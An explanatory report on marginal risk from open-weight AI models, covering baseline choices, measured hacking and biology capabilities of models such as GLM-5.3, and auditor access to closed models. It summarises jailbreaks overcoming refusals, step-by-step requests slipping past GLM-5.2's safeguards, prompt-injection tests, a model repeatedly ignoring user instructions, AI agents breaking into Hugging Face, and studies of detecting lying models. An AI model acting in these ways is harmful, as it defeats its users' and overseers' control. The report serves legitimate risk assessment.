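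OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" in biology compared with existing open-weight models. They had not fine-tuned the other developers' models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the level it calls "High" risk, to check it against a limit that did not depend on competitors' models.

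Many developers are less clear about their baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that their safety policies were inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. For *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues reviewed the policies of thirteen organisations that October. At least six, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred in some way to how risky their models were relative to competitors'. Williams and colleagues think comparing risks is generally sensible, but doubt that a competitor's model is a good baseline.

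### How small increases add up

Suppose that open-weight models cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and that each new release raises the total by 10%. A rule that compares each model with the one before it and allows increases of up to 10% would approve every release. After ten releases the total would be:

$100 million × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $259 million

The total risk has grown about 2.6 times, although no release broke the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last a "slippery slope".

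A developer could also make each release look safer by releasing more often. If it split each 10% increase in risk across two releases, each would add only about 4.9%, but the total would rise just as fast. The AI researcher David Krueger makes this point in *marginal risk is bs* and adds that the number of developers matters too. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

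The best reply is that the total does not have to grow, because defences can improve between releases. If hospitals, banks and software companies reduced the expected harm by about 9% after each release, they would cancel out the 10% increases. The *International AI Safety Report* also says that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. But a developer that looks only at its own release will not notice whether defences are keeping up, so someone has to track the total.

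The report therefore recommends deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable. If the limit in this example were $200 million, the first seven releases would bring the total to $195 million, and the eighth would exceed the limit. A fixed limit stops the slow increase, but it may seem unfair to the eighth developer, whose model is no worse an addition than the earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also worries that fixed limits could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignore them. It acknowledges that comparisons with the current situation can lead to "risk creep", and regards the choice between the two approaches as unresolved.

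Some developers of open-weight models recognise the problem. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. They want developers to test a model most thoroughly if it is more capable than the best closed models, and less thoroughly if it is well behind. Used alone, this rule would become more lenient as closed models improved. A model that needed extensive tests in 2026 might need only simple ones two years later, though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

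The framework partly addresses this by also setting "red lines", outcomes it treats as unacceptable however a model compares with others. It says that small increases in risk can compound and that developers should periodically review their threshold for release. It also recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users can remove the safeguards. However, Z.ai would still be applying these rules to its own products. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, saying it relied on a moving target and had no external oversight.

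### When a rival will release an equal model anyway

A developer may believe that holding back its model would achieve little because a competitor is about to publish one that is just as good. Suppose the model would add $60 million of harm a year, and the competitor will publish in three months. By releasing now, the developer adds only the harm from those three months:

$60 million × 3/12 = $15 million

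This is a reasonable use of the formula if the forecast is right. But suppose four developers each expect one of the others to publish within three months. Each calculates a marginal risk of $15 million and decides that the benefits outweigh it. If all four had agreed to wait a year, they would have prevented $60 million of harm. Each developer is right about its own effect, but together they cause four times the harm that any of them counts.

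A commenter on Krueger's post gives a more extreme example, about building dangerous AI rather than releasing weights. Three developers each have an 80% chance of creating an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that its AI is not safe. The probability of disaster is then about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each developer adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk. Together, these marginal contributions add up to less than 9 percentage points, though the total risk is about 89%.

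Krueger's main objection is moral. Krueger asks readers to imagine a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and says that an equally careless laboratory elsewhere would not excuse it. This is true, but the marginal-risk formula leads to the same conclusion, because a second laboratory could start a pandemic of its own and so almost doubles the danger. The formula gives a low figure only when much the same harm would have happened anyway.

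How much the harms from different models overlap depends on the type of harm. If a criminal can choose between two equally good open-weight models, taking one away may change very little. But if chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice, a second such chatbot with its own users will harm additional people. Williams and colleagues argue that even harms from misuse may overlap less than companies assume. Criminals may not know about the more dangerous model or may find it hard to switch to, and two models with different strengths may let them do more than either alone.

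Developers can answer that they do not control their competitors. A company that holds back gives up the benefits of release for certain, while the reduction in harm may last only a few weeks. This reply is strong when the competitor's model is already public, particularly if its weights are, because the developer can download it and check what it can do. OpenAI did this with the three open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss. The argument is much weaker when it depends on a forecast of what a competitor will do, especially since the competitor may be watching what the developer does. If one company's release encourages others to publish sooner, that effect should count as part of the release's marginal risk.

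Some companies have tried to keep this reasoning from lowering everyone's standards. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. But OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a similar exception and committed the company to pressing the US government to reduce the overall risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The companies' conditions could slow a decline in standards, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met them.

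### Rare disasters

An average can also hide rare disasters, which are much harder to estimate than everyday losses such as fraud. If a release has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, its marginal risk is $10 million a year.

If the true probability were one in 10,000, the marginal risk would be $100 million a year. Nobody could discover the mistake by waiting, since even at the higher rate such a pandemic would happen only about once in 10,000 years. For fraud, a few months of records would be enough to check whether the estimate was roughly right.

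Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that the comparison does not have to use an average. An analyst could separately estimate how much a release changes the probability of, say, an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and a government could set a limit on that probability. Another advantage, according to Williams and colleagues, is that relative risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. An experiment might show that people with a model are 50% more likely to complete a dangerous task than people with only a search engine, even if nobody knows how many terrorists would attempt it.

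But a government would still need some idea of the absolute risk before acting on this. A 50% increase in a one-in-a-million danger adds one chance in two million. The same increase in a one-in-a-thousand danger adds one chance in 2,000, which might be intolerable if many people would die.

A company's risk threshold can also miss a rare danger. Meta's February 2025 policy treated a model as a critical risk only if a specific catastrophe would not happen without it. Read strictly, this would exclude a model that doubled the probability of a biological attack if someone might have managed the attack without it. A threshold based on the increase in probability would cover that model.

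These calculations also cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of, which Kapoor and colleagues list as a limit of their framework. They also leave out AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative, so a low score on their six steps does not account for the loss of human control that many catastrophic-risk advocates fear most.

### Who has to provide the evidence

When there is too little evidence to estimate marginal risk, someone still has to decide whether to allow the release. NTIA faced this problem in 2024. Its report found insufficient evidence to justify restrictions on open weights, according to a summary by Public Knowledge, an American campaign group. The report recommended that the government monitor the risks without preventing publication, which in effect meant that people who wanted restrictions had to show that release was dangerous.

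AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) defends this position, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It points out that society does not restrict speech or electricity without specific evidence of harm. It also argues that if governments wait for proof that a model is safe, everyone will have to depend on a few large companies in the meantime. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead argues that decisions about release should depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk", which would require the developer to provide the evidence.

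A developer that had to prove its model has no dangerous use could never publish anything, because nobody can prove that. But if opponents must prove that a model is dangerous, they may not be able to do so before its release, and a restriction imposed afterward cannot recall the copies. NTIA admitted that most research examines models that are already public, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might therefore appear only after release.

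A better approach is to ask how much the missing evidence would cost and what it might prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would add $2 billion of harm. Three months of tests would have an 80% chance of discovering this, and the delay would cost society $25 million in lost benefits. Waiting would prevent an expected:

0.05 × 0.8 × $2 billion = $80 million

The tests are worth the delay. If the chance of serious harm were 1%, they would prevent an expected $16 million of harm, less than the cost of the delay, and the developer should publish without waiting. The expected harm prevented equals the cost of the delay when the chance is about 1.6%. This simple version ignores the cost of false alarms, and people will disagree about the probabilities. Still, it shows why a small model need not face the same demands as one that may be as good at hacking as Mythos.

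It is also reasonable to expect developers to provide some of the evidence, because only they and the people they give access to can test a model before its release. OpenAI could train gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result before publishing the weights, while an outside critic would have had to wait until afterward. A developer can be required to run such tests and publish the results without having to prove that the model is safe.

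People on both sides could accept a policy like the one in the AI Frontiers article, which says governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before a powerful model is released and a written explanation of the release decision. NTIA's plan allowed for something similar. FedScoop reported that the government might compel audits and disclosures to collect evidence, and could eventually restrict access to some models.

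### What the framework can settle

A marginal-risk analysis is most useful when people disagree because they have compared different things. If one person says a model explains how a virus spreads and another says the same information is on Wikipedia, both may be right. Researchers can find out whether people with the model get further than people using the internet, whether an older model would have helped as much, and whether a defence such as an email filter still works. When researchers applied the six steps in 2024, they found that people who treated all misuse of open models as one problem were combining cases with very different evidence.

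The framework doesn't specify how much total risk to accept, or whether a developer should count harm that its competitors would otherwise have caused. Kapoor and colleagues say it also provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, so it cannot be a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. Two people could agree that the model in the worked example adds $10 million of expected harm a year and still disagree about publishing it. One might think that cheaper software and more independent research are worth far more than that, while the other might see the model as one of a series of small increases in risk that add up to a danger nobody would have accepted all at once.

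## What has been measured about the added danger of open weights

Marginal risk depends on more than what a model can do, but researchers have measured models' abilities much better than the other factors. They have done so mostly in hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. They know less about what models can do in biology, and even less about how much damage open-weight models have done.

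### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it was released.

The tests included 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. The 18 easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, while the 8 hardest usually require an expert with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. A longer test, called The Last Ones, simulated a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million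 tokens each.

AISI measured the lag by finding an earlier closed model that had done about equally well and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks. On the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's hacking ability equal to that of Opus 4.6.

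| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several hacking tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
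| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model that stalls halfway through may lack the skill for the next step, or may have lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

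CAISI combined its tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen so that this formula fits the results as well as possible:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then rescales the ability scores for its charts so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time. The scores let CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests, but a single score can hide large differences between subjects. On math problems from school competitions, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a programming test CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

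A lag in months measures how long ago closed models reached the same level, but not how much they have improved since. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, and CAISI scored it at 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. A four-month lag during rapid progress can therefore mean a large difference in ability. AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

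Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models in July. In a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, the most serious outcome is running an attacker's own code on the target. K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

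Other testers found smaller gaps. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Finding a flaw is often easier than building an attack that uses it, which may explain much of the difference from the government tests but can't explain all of it. The post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten private tests based on flaws the researchers had previously found, including one at a major American bank. The models had to exploit the flaws as well as find them, and the older GLM-5.1 still beat Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. Ten tests are too few to overturn the institutes' results, but they show how much the measured lag can depend on who chooses the tasks.

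### Cost and repeated attempts

An attacker can make up for a weaker model by running it more often, if it is cheap enough. AISI estimated the cost of its tests from each developer's advertised prices. A full 100-million-token attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker's real costs could differ, because these are list prices and AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services.

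Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

That is about the same as a single attempt with one of the best closed models. Failed attempts in the test cost only money, because the simulated network has no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. On a well-defended network, the first clumsy attempt might alert someone, leaving the attacker little use for the other nine. The two institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

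### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's report

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's assessment of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which compared it with Mythos Preview. Vonk (2026) gives the main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
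|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of an open-source program (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

The difference on ExploitBench, 12.2% against 13.7%, is small enough to be due to chance. The second test had few successes, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had none. If GLM-5.2 could solve 4% of such tasks, its chance of failing all 100 would have been under 2%, so GLM-5.3's improvement is probably real.

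Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 the way an attacker might. One researcher set the model to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack on Chrome from a known flaw, using eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, this would have cost $20.40. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

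Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, published its own assessment on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models.

| ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
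|---|---|---|
| CAISI: best of three attempts, with credit for partial success | 61.1% | 100% for the best American model |
| Anthropic: complete attacks only, every attempt counted | 12.2% | 13.7% for Mythos Preview |

The two reports' main findings are compatible, although the reports sound as if they disagree. GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview, which came out four months earlier, so it is about four months behind. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, its own model from April, which makes the gap look small, while CAISI compared it with the best models available in September. CAISI's comparison is better for judging who has the stronger AI. For someone who runs a hospital network, it matters more that anyone with the hardware can now run a model about as good as the one Anthropic withheld.

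Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with many dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these tests at the end of 2025, and that closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026.

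Irregular also found a reason to distrust some hacking scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it spot what had been changed. This helps much less with a real flaw, because the remembered version usually contains the flaw too. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem probably affects estimates of what models can do more than comparisons between them.

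When the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway. This endangers the model's own users, who may have given it a limited task and access to their systems. CAISI tested a related danger in GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the model had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever took control of it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system kept refining, though not as long as the closed American models.

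### Attacks on Firefox and Chrome

Tests on simulated networks and old flaws leave open whether a model could attack software people use now. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using current versions of Firefox in an offline environment.

When programmers repair a flaw in an open-source browser, they usually publish the repair before most users receive it. Until those users update, anyone who understands the repair can work out the flaw and attack them. This used to take considerable expertise, which limited how many attackers could do it. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest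 attempt took 12 hours. Just by opening the attacker's web page, a user could have lost files and saved passwords.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, most of it before they had a method that worked. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay some of that, though only once. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success, but they do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from attacks that use better instructions or stronger open-weight models.

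The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, undisclosed flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it on October 27. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall. They recommend that developers release updates faster and keep repairs private until they can deliver them. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

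The researchers used GLM-5.3 through paid hosting services, including Z.ai's own, and described the work as a security exercise. Hosting companies can screen requests, but no provider refused or intervened, so screening added no protection in this case.

### What attackers could use instead

How much danger GLM-5.3 adds depends on the baseline. The NTIA's demanding test compares a release with the open-weight models already in circulation, in this case GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 added a good deal of hacking ability. GLM-5.2 solved none of the 100 tasks in which GLM-5.3 sometimes took full control of a program, and K3 never ran its own code on the target in the ExploitBench tasks. Z.ai therefore could not have argued that GLM-5.3 added little hacking ability to what people could already download, as OpenAI could argue about gpt-oss in 2025.

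The added danger is less clear when open models are compared with closed ones. CAISI and Anthropic both tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public cannot use the models that way, and could not use Mythos Preview at all. A four-month lag may therefore understate how much GLM-5.3 adds to what an attacker can do if they can't get past those safeguards.

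Fasano and colleagues tried to measure the difference in simulated scenarios. Three simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while none worked on Claude with its safeguards on. But only one of the three can be tried on Claude, because Anthropic's API doesn't allow the others, so the test mostly confirms that people who have the weights can do things to a model that customers can't. Claude's perfect score also doesn't mean its safeguards always hold, since Anthropic itself has reported that hackers and weapon builders have used Claude.

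GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards also depended heavily on how people asked. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. Many of the same steps are part of legitimate security work, so developers find it hard to train a model to refuse them.

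### Biology

Much less of the biological evidence concerns current open-weight models. OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss measured how well models did on tests, not what people could do with their help. Its comparison with other open-weight models is also out of date. GLM-5.2 came out ten months after gpt-oss, and CAISI rates its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

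CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did with their public safeguards on, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, so a confident wrong answer would have counted the same as a correct one. The result is therefore evidence of how willing GLM-5.2 is to help, but little evidence of how useful that help would be.

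On general science questions, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scores close to the best closed models. It scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level questions, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview, and 74.5% on a harder set drawn from science olympiads, against 83.0%. Both tests cover much more than biology, and neither involves laboratory work, which depends on practical skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. AISI cautions that the four-to-seven-month lag it reports applies only to hacking, so the lag for biology may be different.

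Researchers can measure practical help with a controlled trial. They randomly assign beginners to work with either a model or only the internet, give both groups the same harmless laboratory tasks, and compare how many succeed. This measures what AI adds to web search. To measure what a new open-weight model adds, a trial would also need a group using an older one. Trials of closed models are still informative because open-weight models may later reach the same ability, but people running them would not face the closed models' safeguards.

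Small trials can easily miss a real effect when few beginners succeed. Suppose 5% of beginners would complete a set of tasks with the internet and 10% would do so with a model. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A trial with 50 in each group would probably find no clear difference, even though the model doubled the success rate. A larger trial would still not measure most of what determines the harm, including how many people want to carry out an attack and whether they could get the materials.

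### Recorded attacks

The clearest harm on record from open-weight models is still the images of child sexual abuse that people made with Stable Diffusion. There is little public evidence about their use in hacking. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. This shows that attackers use freely available AI tools, but it is weaker evidence about open weights, because an "agent" can mean the software that directs a model, and open-source software can also direct a closed model.

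Citing an article by Lambert, Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming predictions, but it would be unsurprising if the rate of attacks were lower. The weights had been public for about 39 days. By a rough calculation, if GLM-5.3 had been causing an average of three publicly attributed attacks a month, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 2%. At an average of one a month, the chance would be about 27%.

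Attacks are also much harder to trace to open-weight models. Anthropic could describe how hackers used Claude because their requests passed through its servers. The victim of an attack that used GLM-5.3 might find the attacker's tools but never learn which model wrote them. The published cases therefore overrepresent closed models, and counting them cannot show which kind of model attackers use more.

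### Help to defenders and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, according to Axios.

Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct what an intruder did, and automated filters can misclassify this work as preparing an attack. Safeguards that hinder criminals can therefore also hinder victims who urgently need help and can't wait for an exception. Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at this kind of investigation, so Hugging Face may have lost little by switching. Limits on open weights would not have prevented the breach, which involved OpenAI's models.

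This is a single case, and the choice of baseline matters as much for benefits as for harms. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have tried an earlier open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, or asked a closed developer for the special access that some security teams have. The benefit of releasing GLM-5.2 was whatever it did better or sooner than those alternatives would have, and nobody has measured that.

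Developers report larger counts of flaws found by their models, but these are harder to attribute to open weights. Z.ai says its GLM models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and Axios reports that the company rates more than 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity. Anthropic says that the organisations it let use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Finding a flaw makes users safer only after someone repairs it and they install the repair, and these totals don't measure either step. Anthropic's partners also found flaws without any release of weights, and Z.ai could have scanned other people's code without publishing its models. Publishing models mainly helps defenders whom no company has chosen for access, such as a volunteer who maintains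 a small program, or a company under attack whose usual AI model refuses to examine the evidence.

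## Whether access for auditors can replace public release

Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview without publishing its weights. A developer could similarly give outside auditors access to a closed model, and let them see much more of it than customers do. If auditors could check the model as well as someone who had downloaded it, reliability critics would have less need for public weights. The developer could still withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

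Auditors usually get much less access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outsiders often had only API access to the leading models, at the developer's discretion.

### Forms of access

An auditor with an ordinary API account can send requests and record the answers. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that an informative audit needs at least this much access. The auditor can choose what to test instead of waiting for complaints, and the same test works on models of any design. They also say the answers are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is a little too strong, since researchers have found that ChatGPT behaves differently in the app and through the API.

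Testing for dangerous behaviour often breaks a developer's rules. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and the developer may be unable to tell this request from a criminal's. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action over good-faith, public-interest research, as long as the researchers follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close these researchers' accounts.

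For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement for themselves at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the paper, so two of the best-known reliability critics have backed a way of testing closed models that doesn't require companies to publish weights. A safe harbour makes it safer for researchers to query a model, but they still see only its outputs.

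Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access, which includes the weights, allows stronger attacks, closer study of how a model works, and fine-tuning. A tester with only an API has to search largely by trial and error for a prompt that defeats a model's refusals. A tester with the weights can use software to calculate how changing each part of the prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, and try the most promising changes first. Either kind of access can be enough to prove a weakness, but a failed attack is much better evidence of safety if the tester had the weights.

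Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how a company built and deployed a model, including its code, training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor who can see which internal tests a model failed knows where to look for problems. Because a finding of "no problems" can mean different things depending on what the auditor could examine, Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had.

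Not all researchers need full access to a model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed that developers build research APIs and give each project the least access it needs. They distinguished between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Someone studying bias might need many answers along with their probabilities, while an interpretability researcher has to read and change activations. A research API could provide either without giving researchers the weights.

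Bucknall and Trager's review of published research and interviews with researchers found that lack of access often hindered research, though the access needed varied greatly between fields. The drawback of their proposal is that somebody has to decide what a project needs before it begins. Exploratory research often changes direction, and a researcher with downloaded weights can follow an unexpected result without applying for permission.

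### How much access an audit needs

More access does not always make an audit much better. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, which they used as a measure of computing power.

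One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. For this task, more queries and more computing power helped more than seeing inside the classifier. To see why queries matter, suppose a lending model approves 50% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. If an auditor tests 100 applications from each group, the standard error of the measured gap (its typical error from chance) is about 7 percentage points, larger than the gap itself. With 2,500 from each group, it falls to about 1.4 points.

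Another task was to detect cheating by the developer. The auditor sent a query and had to judge whether the reported answer was the model's response to that query or to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive in this task. This matters for closed models because an auditor who works through the developer's servers has to trust that the developer ran the correct model on the query the auditor sent.

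In the third task, the auditor had to tell whether a language model was lying. Most of the benefit of access came from seeing the activations of one hidden layer close to the model's output, and seeing more layers added little. More access sometimes didn't help with kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could bargain over access. A company that refuses to reveal activations might offer more queries instead, which would be an adequate substitute in a fairness audit but a poor one for detecting manipulation. The exact exchange rates may not hold for the largest models, since most of the classifiers' inputs had only five features and the language models had 24 to 72 billion parameters. The experiment also required full access to every model, which the researchers had because they trained the classifiers themselves and used language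 models with public weights. Research on how to audit closed models can therefore depend on open ones.

### What companies offer and what laws require

Companies promised auditors much more access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed a letter that set conditions for these arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

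Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

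METR had already run a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. The British and American government institutes also test some closed models before release.

Voluntary access can be very narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Hugging Face investigated the same breach with GLM-5.2, which it could use however it liked without anyone's permission.

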